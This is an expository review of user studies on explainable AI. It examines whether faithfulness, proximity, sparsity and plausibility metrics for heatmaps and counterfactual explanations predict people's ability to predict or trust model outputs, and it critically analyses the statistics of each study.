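Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly on Husky vs. Wolf, and Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients did on Leaves. None of the methods helped on ImageNet. Utility scores are not quite comparable across tasks, because Utility is a ratio and has less room to rise where people already do well. Participants without explanations were right about 75% of the time on Leaves, so even perfect predictions would have given a Utility of only 1.33, slightly less than Grad-CAM's score on Husky vs. Wolf.

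Colin and colleagues then compared Utility with each method's Deletion score, which measures how fast the model's output falls as the most important pixels are removed. The relationship was weak and, if anything, negative. Some of the methods that did best on Deletion were the least useful to people on the two tasks where heatmaps helped. Two other faithfulness metrics predicted usefulness no better. The researchers warn that focusing too heavily on faithfulness may come at the expense of usefulness.

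Any metric would have had difficulty predicting these human results, because the methods' usefulness to people varied between tasks. Saliency, for example, tied for last on Husky vs. Wolf but tied for first on Leaves. Across the six methods, the Utility scores on those two tasks correlate at only about 0.18. Chance accounts for some of this inconsistency, because five of the six scores on Leaves lie between 1.10 and 1.13. That range is about two percentage points of accuracy, roughly the random error expected when groups of 30 people answer 21 questions each.

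The best method may also depend on the size of the feature that the model uses. The model for Husky vs. Wolf used a large area of background, which Saliency breaks up into scattered dots. The model for Leaves seemed to use veins and leaf margins, fine details that Saliency picks out but Grad-CAM blurs.

### Where to look and what to look for

Colin and colleagues also think they know why no heatmap helped with the foxes: a heatmap shows which part of an image influences the model, but not which feature of that part matters. Someone who learns that a model relies on an animal's ears still doesn't know whether it responds to pointed ears, large ears or dark ones. This hardly matters with huskies and wolves, because snow and grass look so different that highlighting them is enough, but the two fox species have similar ears, so highlighting the ears explains little.

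To test this idea, the researchers cut out the regions that each method highlighted and used a neural network to estimate how similar the regions from the two classes would look to a person. Greater similarity was associated with lower Utility. The correlation is very strong on Husky vs. Wolf (r is about −0.97, calculated from their published figures), moderate on Leaves (−0.62) and weak on ImageNet (−0.31). Across all 18 combinations of method and task it is about −0.75, but roughly three quarters of that comes from differences between the tasks. There were only three tasks, and they also differed in the model and images used.

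The account is plausible, but the similarity score may not measure only the missing "what". On Husky vs. Wolf, a heatmap that correctly highlights the background produces patches of snow and grass, which look different, while one that wrongly highlights the animals produces patches of similar-looking fur. Low similarity could partly reflect a heatmap's success at finding the right place. A heatmap can also be useful despite highlighting similar regions. On Leaves, Integrated Gradients significantly improved people's predictions, although the regions it highlighted were at least as similar (0.411) as those that any method highlighted in the foxes (0.378 to 0.410).

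The researchers also considered whether some heatmaps were too complicated to read, and used the size of the compressed image to measure complexity. Simpler heatmaps were clearly more useful on Husky vs. Wolf, but the result on Leaves was inconclusive, and the heatmaps for the foxes were no more complex than the others.

### Judging whether the model is right

People often want to judge when to accept a model's answer, which is a different skill from predicting that answer. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 lay participants images with the model's label and confidence for each, and asked whether the label was correct. Some participants also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training images with the same label. The model had labelled a third of the test images correctly and made ordinary mistakes on another third.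 The remaining third had been altered to fool it.

| Shown alongside the label and confidence | Correct answers, ImageNet | Correct answers, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the main object, made without the model | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

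On ImageNet, the differences between the three heatmaps were not significant, although one of them contained no information about the model. The similar images helped significantly more than Grad-CAM. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with either similar images or Extremal Perturbation than with no explanation, probably because most participants could not tell closely related breeds apart. In a smaller test on 11 machine-learning researchers, those shown similar images also did better than those shown Grad-CAM (76.7% against 68.0%), but each group had only five or six people.

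Nguyen and colleagues then checked whether people judged an image more accurately when the heatmap overlapped better with a box drawn around the object. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation (r) was between 0.15 and 0.22 on three overlap metrics. For Grad-CAM on the dog images, and for Extremal Perturbation on both datasets, r was between −0.12 and 0.07.

These correlations cover 150 images per dataset, far more data points than a comparison of six methods, but they have two weaknesses. First, the researchers used only images that the model had labelled correctly, since the boxes mark the true object. Someone who accepted every label would therefore have scored 100%, so the correlations can't show whether better overlap helps people catch mistakes. Second, the "human accuracy" for each image is noisy because it usually came from about two answers. About 32 people used each method, and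 each answered 30 questions drawn from 450 images.

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared three heatmap methods on participants' opinions, participants' performance and computed scores. The 166 participants were graduates in information and communication technology. For each of 12 types of object, they saw three images with heatmaps, estimated what percentage of such images the model classified correctly, and predicted whether it would classify each of six more correctly.

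| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single images | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Best score, out of seven metrics | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The best method depended on the kind of evaluation. Participants were about equally satisfied with the three methods and trusted them about equally. They estimated the model's accuracy significantly better with Grad-CAM than with either of the other methods, but Guided Backpropagation had the best scores on most of the metrics. The benefit to people was small. Even with Grad-CAM, they misjudged about 37% of single images, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

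Grad-CAM's lead may be partly due to how its heatmaps were displayed. Its colours were overlaid on a clearly visible copy of the photograph, while LIME's copy was faint and Guided Backpropagation had none. Kares and colleagues put the original photograph above every heatmap to reduce this difference, but participants in the other two groups still had to match the heatmap to the photograph by eye.

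They also checked whether, within each method, people made smaller errors on the types of object whose heatmaps scored better. Seven metrics and three methods gave 21 possible relationships. Twelve were significant, but only five of those were in the expected direction. For example, better Deletion scores went with smaller errors for Guided Backpropagation and LIME, and better overlap with the object went with smaller errors for Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation. But for two of the methods, smaller errors also went with heatmaps that changed more when the image changed slightly, which counts as a fault on the usual robustness metric.

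The statistical analysis probably overstates how many of these relationships are real. It allowed for differences between participants but not between types of object, and everyone using a method saw the same 12 sets of heatmaps. Hundreds of answers were therefore matched to only 12 distinct values of each metric. If people tend to guess that a model is about 75% accurate, they will do well on any type of object for which that is true, whatever the heatmap looks like, and a metric that happens to be high for those objects will appear to predict better performance.

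Deletion scores related differently to human performance across methods than within them. Of the three methods, Guided Backpropagation had the best Deletion score but did not produce the best human performance. Within two of the methods, where every heatmap had the same visual style, better Deletion scores went with better human performance. The 12 types of object are too few to establish that Deletion predicts human performance within a method, but the difference is a reason not to dismiss Deletion after comparing a handful of methods.

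### Ratings of counterfactual explanations

For counterfactual explanations, researchers have mostly correlated metrics with people's opinions of the explanations. Liedeker and colleagues had 167 participants rate 85 counterfactuals from three datasets: 30 about whether a mushroom is poisonous, 30 about obesity levels and 25 about heart disease. Each participant saw 12 of them, shown as tables with the changed features highlighted, and about 24 people rated each one. The researchers averaged the five ratings described earlier into a quality score and compared it with seven metrics.

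Only the trust score, which measures how firmly a counterfactual sits within its new class, correlated significantly with the quality score across all 85 (r = 0.307, p = 0.004). The correlation would remain significant after a standard correction for testing seven metrics, but the trust score accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the ratings. For every other metric, including sparsity and proximity, r was between −0.1 and 0.1.

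The overall figures combine datasets with opposite patterns. In the mushroom dataset, sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity correlated negatively with several of the ratings (between −0.38 and −0.64). In the obesity dataset, diversity, completeness and the trust score correlated positively (between 0.37 and 0.52). No correlation was significant in the heart disease dataset. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred small changes to the mushrooms and more comprehensive explanations of obesity. They suggest that this difference may be due to the number of possible outcomes, since the obesity model predicts one of seven classes and the other two models predict one of two.

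That reading assumes that a higher number means a better rating. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), and the paper does not mention reversing it. If the researchers kept the original scale, a higher number means a worse rating, and all their conclusions about what people preferred should be reversed. People would then have liked counterfactuals less when the trust score was higher. The datasets would disagree either way.

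Combining the metrics did not help much. The researchers tried all 127 combinations in five types of statistical model and tested each model on counterfactuals that had not been used to fit it. They measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative when a model does worse than guessing the average rating. The average R² was −1.25 for linear regression and −0.47 for random forests, the best of the five types. In the example they report in most detail, satisfaction with the heart disease counterfactuals, the best of the 127 random forests reached 0.33. Picking the best of so many attempts on 25 counterfactuals makes a result look better than it is. The poor averages are not conclusive either, because a model with seven inputs can learn very little from about 20 examples.

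Even a perfect correlation would have shown only that these metrics predict people's opinions, because participants did not predict the model's output, correct its mistakes or use it for a task. One of the five questions was about the accuracy of the model's prediction rather than the explanation. Ratings can correlate with performance, but how strongly depends on the question. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people who made smaller errors in a test were more satisfied with their practice (the correlation between satisfaction and error was −0.39) and rated the explanations as more powerful (−0.32). Their satisfaction with the AI agent was almost unrelated to their errors (−0.07). Doing well may have raised the first two ratings, rather than the reverse, since people tend to enjoy something more when they do well at it.

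### Which change would an applicant choose?

Asking people to choose between two counterfactuals avoids some problems with rating scales. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) gave 20 crowd workers 20 imaginary loan refusals, each with two sets of changes that would lead to approval. Participants chose the set with the better proximity score in 63.81% of cases and the sparser set in about 69%. Random choice would give 50%, so both metrics partly predicted which set people preferred.

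The researchers selected pairs in which plain proximity favoured one option and a weighted version favoured the other, so the 63.81% is not a general measure of how well proximity predicts people's choices. They set the weights by their own judgement of how hard each feature is to change, and participants often disagreed with them. One participant said they would rather move from a private employer to the government than borrow less. Plain proximity might have done better or worse on pairs where the two versions agreed.

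A second study replaced the researchers' weights with personal ones. In an hour-long interview, 41 participants, many recruited through a university, chose between pairs of options for 25 loan refusals. The researchers used these choices to estimate how hard each person found it to change income, credit score, job type, education or the size of the loan. In a second interview, participants chose the option with the better personally weighted score 80.2% of the time, over 15 new refusals each. Participants also had limits. For example, one would not consider any option that needed a credit score above 780, because getting there would take years of on-time payments. Rounding the figures made no difference.

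Choudhury and colleagues combined these findings into a model of how applicants choose. It discards any option that goes beyond one of the person's limits, then picks the remaining option with the lowest personally weighted distance. It correctly predicted 27 of 32 choices (84.37%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 93%). The sample was small because only 32 of the 369 scenarios in that part of the study left the participant with two acceptable options. The researchers acknowledge that they built the model from the same study and may have overfitted it. The result is well above 63.81%, but the two figures come from different people and different pairs. The 80.2% is stronger evidence for personal weights, since the researchers estimated the weights in one session and tested them in another on some 600 choices.

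A larger study suggests that distance matters only at the very low end. In *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima recruited 362 people in Japan who were interested in a car loan. Participants submitted their real details, received a refusal and rated five sets of changes. One set was among the sparsest available, one was among the closest, and three were chosen at random from the rest. Participants' acceptance of the changes did not correlate with distance. Their willingness to act was highest at the smallest distance and roughly constant beyond it, a pattern that a single correlation coefficient can easily hide. Searching for the closest counterfactual might therefore be worthwhile, even though a better proximity score makes no difference over most of the range.

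Because each person in the study rated several distances, differences between cautious and ambitious applicants cannot explain the result. However, the study measured only intentions, since nobody had to change jobs or improve their English to get the loan.

Work on personal costs has since moved towards simulation. Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026) found in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* that costs learned from pairwise choices performed best on their tests, but only when language models supplied many of the choices.

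### How much a missing correlation proves

Whether a correlation is statistically significant depends on its size and on the number of data points, $n$:

$$t=\frac{r\sqrt{n-2}}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

With six methods, $t$ must exceed 2.78 to be significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a correlation stronger than about 0.81. Recruiting more participants makes each method's Utility score more precise but does not lower the required correlation, because there are still only six scores to correlate.

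| Data points | $n$ | Correlation needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Methods in the study by Kares and colleagues | 3 | 0.997 |
| Methods on one task in the study by Colin and colleagues | 6 | 0.81 |
| Types of object within one method, Kares and colleagues | 12 | 0.58 |
| Counterfactuals from one dataset, Liedeker and colleagues | 25 or 30 | 0.40 or 0.36 |
| All the counterfactuals, Liedeker and colleagues | 85 | 0.21 |
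| Images within one method, Nguyen and colleagues | 150 | 0.16 |

If faithfulness correlated with usefulness at 0.5 across all possible attribution methods, a study of six methods would detect the relationship about one time in six. If such a study found a correlation of exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.81 to 0.81. The results on Deletion therefore show that it is not a near-perfect guide to usefulness, but it could still be a moderately good one. The results are also too weak to support the warning that greater faithfulness makes explanations less useful.

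Pooling several tasks adds data points but less information than it seems to, because the same six methods appear in each task. Differences between tasks can also create a correlation that has nothing to do with the methods, or hide a real one.

Noisy measurements weaken correlations further. If $\rho_s$ and $\rho_u$ are the reliabilities of the score and of the human result, each between 0 and 1, the correlation that researchers should expect to observe is

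$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_s\,\rho_u}$$

If two answers per image gave human accuracy a reliability of 0.3, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.22 even with a perfectly reliable metric. The highest correlation that Nguyen and colleagues found was 0.22. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied reliability measures from psychological testing to faithfulness metrics and found that the metrics can also be unreliable, giving inconsistent results from one heatmap to the next. A metric that cannot rank heatmaps consistently is a poor proxy for human results, but a better measure of faithfulness might still predict them.

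A narrow range of explanations has a similar effect. Liedeker and colleagues picked their 85 counterfactuals to vary as much as possible on the seven metrics, but all were valid and came from a single method that already searches for close and plausible changes. Their average quality scores varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.22 on a four-point scale. A metric could separate good counterfactuals from very bad ones and still fail to rank counterfactuals that people like about equally.

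Explanation methods also differ in ways other than their scores, such as how their results are displayed. If a highly faithful method produces speckled heatmaps that aren't overlaid on the photograph, the harm from the presentation can cancel the benefit of the faithfulness. The correlation would then be zero even though making any one method more faithful would help people.

### What a better correlational study would need

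A study needs about 29 independent explanation methods to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and about 14 to have the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.7. Researchers could reach these numbers partly by varying the settings of existing methods, such as the patch size in Occlusion or the weight a counterfactual search puts on distance. But ten versions of Grad-CAM share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so they add less information than ten separate methods, and the analysis has to account for this.

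The explanations should cover a wide range of scores, including some that are deliberately poor. But a few random heatmaps could produce a strong correlation by themselves, so researchers should also report the result without them. The explanations should look as similar as possible, with the same colours, background image and amount of highlighting. Counterfactuals should use the same wording and units.

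Researchers should test each explanation with enough participants to get a reliable human result, and report that reliability so that readers can judge how high the correlation could have been. The outcome should be how well people perform a task with the explanation compared with without it, though ratings can be a useful addition. Studies also need several tasks, because the usefulness of Saliency and the apparent effect of diversity both changed from one dataset to another. Researchers should estimate the correlation within each task before combining the results.

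Researchers should also specify in advance which metric they expect to predict which outcome, and in which direction. Kares and colleagues found 12 significant relationships out of 21 but still had trouble interpreting them. A confidence interval would be more informative than stating only whether a metric correlates with human performance, and a plot could reveal thresholds like the one for willingness to act.

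Even a strong correlation would not show whether raising the benchmark score helps people. To test this, researchers have to vary the score themselves, as Baer and colleagues did when they gave participants explanations at four fixed levels of correctness.

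## Experiments that vary one benchmarked property

Researchers who build the explanations themselves can set one property at chosen levels and keep everything else the same, which they can't do when they compare existing methods. Suppose that people's accuracy $u$ depends on an explanation's faithfulness score $s$ and on how easy the explanation is to read, $v$, plus random error $\varepsilon$:

$$u=a+bs+cv+\varepsilon$$

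A developer wants to know $b$, the benefit of raising the score alone. Fitting a straight line to the scores and human results of many existing methods estimates something else:

$$b+c\,\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s,v)}{\operatorname{Var}(s)}$$

The second term disappears only if readability makes no difference to people or is unrelated to the score. Otherwise it can cancel out $b$, as when more faithful methods tend to produce speckled, hard-to-read heatmaps. An experimenter can remove the term by giving every explanation the same appearance. Assigning participants at random addresses differences between people, since quick or careful participants are equally likely to be assigned to any level of the score.

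### Heatmaps at four levels of correctness

Baer and colleagues varied faithfulness, which they call correctness. They randomly assigned 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree to explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. In a forward simulation task, participants saw a curve with a heatmap over it and predicted whether an AI would label the curve Class A or Class B.

Each curve had 200 time points. The researchers started with a random walk, a line that drifts up and down by chance, and added a peak for Class A or a valley for Class B, 30 points wide and anywhere on the curve. The random walk had peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants were unlikely to spot the added one without the heatmap. A fully correct heatmap showed where the added feature was but not whether it was a peak or a valley, so participants still had to look at the curve and work out the rule.

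The researchers made a heatmap less correct by sliding the highlighted region sideways. A heatmap that was 70% correct covered 21 of the 30 decisive points, plus nine neighbouring points that carried no information. They also added noise and smoothing to every heatmap to make it resemble the output of a real attribution method. Colour, smoothness and general appearance were the same at all four levels of correctness.

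Participants practised on 20 curves, seeing the AI's label after each prediction, and then predicted the AI's labels for 20 more without feedback. Someone who guessed would be right half the time.

| Correctness of the heatmaps | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Described the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
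| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

Accuracy was 14.6 points lower with heatmaps that were 70% correct than with fully correct ones (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 22.2), and 16.5 points lower with heatmaps that were 55% correct (9.0 to 24.0). The heatmaps differed only in where the highlighted region was, so the experiment shows that the loss of correctness caused the drop, whereas none of the correlational studies could have established causation.

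The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, which is unfortunate because Baer and colleagues think real explanation methods could plausibly differ by about this much. Accuracy was 6.6 points lower at 85%, but the confidence interval runs from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. That range includes both no loss and a loss of ten points (two extra mistakes in 20 predictions), which was the smallest difference the researchers wanted to be able to rule out.

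### Is there a threshold?

People's accuracy was only 1.9 points lower at 55% correctness than at 70%, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a drop of ten points or more. They interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100% correctness, below which further errors don't affect people's predictions.

Scores may have plateaued because they were already close to guessing. Participants with 70% correct heatmaps scored only 4.4 points above the roughly 50% expected from guessing. A further ten-point fall would have put the next group at about 44%, which is worse than guessing. Ruling out such a fall is therefore weak evidence about whether people can tell a 70% correct heatmap from a 55% correct one. The two drops before the plateau were about the same size (6.6 and 8.1 points), so the results fit a steady decline that stops at the level of guessing about as well as they fit a sudden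 threshold.

Under either reading, a developer who raised a method's correctness from 55% to 70% would barely have helped these participants. But the level of correctness at which explanations become useless probably depends on the task. If the decisive peaks had been easier to recognise, people might still have learned something from heatmaps that were 55% correct, and the plateau would have started lower or not appeared.

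Baer and colleagues' percentages also don't correspond to published benchmark scores. The team measured correctness as overlap with a known region because they could not have set a score such as Deletion to an exact level. Every heatmap a participant saw was wrong by the same amount, whereas a real method with an average overlap of 85% might be perfect on most inputs and badly wrong on a few. People could find such uneven errors either easier or harder to learn from.

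### Learners and guessers

Few participants who saw fully correct heatmaps scored near their group's mean of 69%. Of the 51 people in that group, 23 got at least 80% of their predictions right, while many of the others scored close to 50%. If the 23 had averaged 90% and the other 28 had averaged 52%, the group mean would have been 69%. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody scored above 75%. The standard deviations are consistent with this pattern. Guessing on 20 curves would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points, which is close to the figures for the two groups with the least correct heatmaps and less than half the figure for the group with fully correct heatmaps.

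Lower correctness therefore reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it. Those who worked it out seem to have done so quickly. The average for the group shown fully correct explanations was reliably above chance by the seventh practice curve, while no other group's average rose reliably above chance during practice.

More than half of the participants who saw a perfect heatmap still scored below 80%. Baer and colleagues don't know why, but some participants may not have understood that the highlighting showed where to look. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 of the 200 participants described only the heatmap and never mentioned the curve beneath it.

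People who predicted well did not always describe the rule correctly. Of the 23 people who scored at least 80% with fully correct heatmaps, 12 described the peaks and valleys, nine described something else, such as the overall trend, and two reported no pattern. Some of the nine may have grasped the rule intuitively but been unable to put it into words. Others may have learned which highlighted shapes went with which label without understanding what the AI responded to.

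Slightly more people described the right rule in the 85% group than in the fully correct group (17 compared with 14), but fewer of them scored at least 80% (8 of the 17, compared with 12 of the 14). Slightly misplaced highlighting may still let people discover the rule but make it harder to apply to a new curve. The difference could also be partly due to how the descriptions were coded, because even a brief mention of "peaks" counted as correct.

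Participants' confidence fell much less than their accuracy. In the fully correct group, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 70% and 55% groups, where participants did barely better than guessing, 40% and 37% agreed. Ratings of the explanations correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the heatmaps were fully correct (between 0.28 and 0.43), and mostly hardly at all when they were not. A developer who relied on ratings would be least likely to notice a problem when the explanations were wrong.

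The experiment had no group without heatmaps. Such a group would probably have scored close to 50%, because the random walk hid the decisive feature so well, but without it nobody can tell whether the 70% correct heatmaps were useless or drew people away from the right place. There was also no trained model. The "AI" was a label the researchers assigned when they generated each curve, and it always followed the true rule, so a heatmap that was right about the AI was also right about the task. If a real model has learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, a heatmap can be right about the model but wrong about the task. Baer and colleagues suggest that a future experiment should vary these two kinds of correctness separately.

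### Closest and plausible counterfactuals

Isolating one property is harder with counterfactual explanations, because properties such as plausibility and proximity depend on one another. Kuhl and colleagues tested the effect of a plausibility constraint in the Alien Zoo, the game in which players choose plants to feed aliens. Some players received the counterfactual closest to the diet they had chosen, while others received the closest one that appeared in the model's training data.

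The researchers expected the plausible counterfactuals to work better because they thought repeatedly seeing real examples would teach players what the data looked like. They recruited 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowd-work site, and analysed results from the 74 who passed quality checks. Of these, 40 saw the closest counterfactuals and 34 saw plausible ones. Everyone played 12 rounds and saw counterfactuals after every second round.

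Contrary to expectations, players with the closest counterfactuals built up larger packs, and the gap between the groups changed significantly over the rounds (p = 0.017). The gap was significant only in rounds 11 and 12, and was not significant when averaged over the whole game (p = 0.112).

The evidence for the late gap is mixed. The published t values for the last two rounds appear to be swapped, since each fits the p-value and effect size given for the other round. Once they are switched back, the p-value for round 11 (0.012) does not seem to be corrected for the 12 rounds compared, and only the difference in round 12 would remain significant after a standard correction. That difference was large, at 1.1 standard deviations.

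Pack size also exaggerates differences in learning. Each round multiplies the pack by a factor between 0 and 2, so a player who finds the best diet in round 8 can finish with four times as many aliens as one who finds it in round 10. A few players who found it early could account for much of the gap between the group averages.

Excluding participants probably did not create the result. The quality checks removed 16 people from the plausible group and 10 from the closest group. If unhelpful counterfactuals had led some players to stop trying, removing those players would have made the plausible group look better than it was.

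### Why the closest counterfactuals may have worked better

Kuhl and colleagues offer several explanations. Their players knew nothing about alien diets, so one diet seemed as likely as another and a realistic example had no special meaning. Psychologists have found that people judge an imagined alternative more plausible the closer it is to what happened, so the closest counterfactuals may have felt like the more plausible ones. A near miss can also motivate people to try again, and a counterfactual that differs from the player's choice in many ways takes more effort to understand.

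The dataset may also explain the result, because it gave the plausibility constraint little chance to help. The full dataset contained every combination of plants equally often, and the researchers trained the model on a sample chosen so that the closest and plausible counterfactuals would differ. A diet missing from the sample was therefore as realistic as one included in it. The constraint moved counterfactuals further from the player's choice without making them more typical of the alien world. In a loan dataset, a combination may be missing because it is impossible, such as a 19-year-old with 15 years in the same job, and counterfactuals that avoid it could help an applicant.

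Irrelevant changes may explain part of that disadvantage. Only three of the five plants affected the aliens' growth. A search for the smallest change is unlikely to alter the other two, but the nearest diet in the sample may differ on them as well. If a player learns that one more leaf of plant 2 would have produced a larger pack, the lesson is fairly clear. If the suggested diet also has two fewer leaves of plant 1 and one more of plant 3, the player can't tell which change mattered. The closest counterfactuals might therefore have worked better because they changed fewer features, because the changes were smaller, or both. The two methods Kuhl and colleagues compared differed in all these respects, so their result can't be attributed to proximity alone.

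It is also unclear how much the more successful players understood. When players were asked which of the five plants were relevant, those given the closest counterfactuals classified 2.9 correctly on average and those given the plausible ones 3.2, compared with 2.5 expected from random answers. The difference between the groups was not significant, but only the plausible group did significantly better than chance. Players can build up a pack by copying the suggested diets without learning the rule, so the game may partly measure how well those diets work. The groups didn't differ in how useful they found the counterfactuals.

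Kuhl and colleagues limit their conclusion to novices exploring an unfamiliar system, and say that larger studies need to confirm it. They also note that every change in the game was possible and had no side effects. By contrast, a loan applicant can't become younger, and someone whose income rises will probably save more too. People might also distrust an explanation that makes an implausible suggestion about a domain they know well, which could not happen with the game's alien plants.

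### Correct and deliberately wrong explanations

Several experiments have compared correct explanations with ones that researchers knew to be wrong. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) asked 136 people, many of them experienced birdwatchers, to identify 12 birds. Participants first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with an explanation and answered again. The AI was wrong about half the birds, and its explanations were wrong for half of the birds it got right and half of those it got wrong. For the explanation, some participants read a description of the bird's features, while others saw the three most similar photographs from the training data.

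Non-experts identified 48.8% of the birds with correct descriptions and 42.9% with incorrect ones. The difference was larger with photographs, at 49.3% and 36.7%. These differences are less certain than they look, because the published significance tests on accuracy compare experts with non-experts rather than correct with incorrect explanations. In a separate analysis of how people used the AI, non-experts switched to its right answers significantly more often when the photographs were correct. Whether the descriptions were correct made almost no difference to this. Wording an explanation confidently ("definitely") rather than cautiously ("might be") made no significant difference either.

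Correct explanations could mislead experts. An explanation was correct if all three of its photographs showed the species the AI had named. When an expert had identified a bird correctly and the AI then named the wrong species, the expert kept the right answer 57% of the time if the explanation was incorrect and 29% of the time if it was correct. Matching photographs made the AI's wrong answer more convincing, while photographs of assorted other species were a sign that it might be wrong. The net effect of better explanations therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. Morrison and colleagues set that rate at 50%, far higher than most people would tolerate in a real tool.

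Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Be Fooled*, removed this complication by making the AI's answers always right. They also tested what people had learned once the AI was gone. Their 160 participants, in four groups of 40, classified buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. They did six alone, 12 with whatever support their group received, and six more alone. The language model GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect explanations. (The first column below is calculated from the published gains.)

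| Support during the main task | Accuracy before | Accuracy with support | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2% | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| AI's answer only | 51.6% | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| AI's answer and a correct explanation | 58.8% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| AI's answer and an incorrect explanation | 52.1% | 86.0% | 63.3% |

While the AI was present, people given incorrect explanations did significantly worse than people given correct ones (p = 0.021), but not significantly worse than people who saw only the AI's answer. Afterwards, when people worked without the AI, the two explanation groups differed by about nine points, which was not significant (p = 0.085). Spitzer and colleagues write in their introduction that incorrect explanations significantly impair people, who then do the task less well on their own, but the planned test did not support this.

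The group with correct explanations was already almost seven points ahead before anyone had seen the AI, apparently by chance, which accounts for most of the nine-point difference. Its accuracy then improved by 13.7 points, compared with 11.2 for the group with incorrect explanations. Its initial lead may also account for some of the difference during the main task.

The clearest sign of lasting harm was in participants' written descriptions of the three styles. A language model scored the descriptions, and its scores agreed well with those of two human raters. People who had read incorrect explanations scored 54.6%, significantly lower than people who had seen only the AI's answers (62.4%) but not significantly lower than people who had read correct explanations (60.0%).

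Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations considered harmful*, gave 22 master's students 19 logic puzzles with answers and explanations from a simulated chatbot. In one puzzle, the chatbot correctly picked "flowers" as the odd word out but explained that the other words were colours, when they were names of flowers. When the chatbot's answer was right, students were significantly less accurate with a misleading explanation than with a good one, but not significantly less confident. Cabitza and colleagues call the study exploratory. Each puzzle seems to have come with only one kind of explanation, so the puzzles with misleading explanations may also have been harder.

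A wrong explanation can also have little effect on people who already have an opinion. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether Eurovision songs had been winners or losers. They compared giving no explanation with giving bogus ones, which sound convincing but don't reflect the AI's reasoning. Participants tended to go with their own intuition.

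### Why two levels are not enough

Comparing good explanations with bad ones can show that wrong explanations can do harm, but it can't validate a graded score, because benchmarks usually rank methods that fall between those extremes. Let $f(c)$ be people's average accuracy with explanations of correctness $c$. An experiment with two levels can show that $f(1)>f(0)$. Someone choosing between methods that score 0.80 and 0.85 needs to know whether $f(0.85)>f(0.80)$. They can't infer this from the first result, because accuracy could rise steadily with correctness, jump at 0.3 and then stay flat, or hardly change until 0.95.

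Baer and colleagues tested four levels of correctness, and their results show that an experiment with only two levels can lead to different conclusions depending on which two are chosen. If they had tested only 55% and 100%, they would have found a large effect and no sign of a plateau, whereas with only 55% and 70% they might have concluded that correctness doesn't matter.

The experiments with deliberately wrong explanations also varied a property other than faithfulness, in this case factual correctness. Morrison and colleagues counted a description as correct if it fitted the species that the AI had named, and Spitzer and colleagues checked explanations against the features of the architectural style. Neither checked what the model had relied on. If a model recognised a warbler by the branch it was sitting on, a description of the branch would be faithful but would count as incorrect,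 and a textbook description of the bird would count as correct even though the model had not used those features. These experiments are therefore better evidence about factual errors in explanations than about the faithfulness scores that researchers use to rank methods.

### Sparsity, diversity and actionability

Baer and colleagues suggest applying their approach to sparsity and to counterfactual explanations, but their experiment varied neither. The experiment by Kuhl and colleagues did not vary sparsity separately from proximity and plausibility. Neither experiment shows whether people perform better with counterfactuals that are sparser, more diverse or more actionable (easier for the person to carry out). The Alien Zoo could not have tested actionability in its existing form, because players could make every change it suggested.

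Ratings provide some indirect evidence. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), 206 people rated counterfactuals for overall satisfaction and seven qualities, including feasibility and complexity. Complexity seemed independent of the rest, so more detailed explanations were not necessarily less satisfying. This weakens the usual argument that people want as few changes as possible, but it doesn't show which counterfactuals they would use more successfully.

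The complexity of an explanation may affect people's speed more than their accuracy. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) describes an earlier experiment that varied the complexity of explanations in a text-based classification task. With more complex explanations, people responded more slowly and found the system less usable, but their decisions were not significantly less accurate. If counterfactuals work the same way, sparser ones might save people time without improving their decisions, and an experiment that measured only accuracy would miss the benefit.

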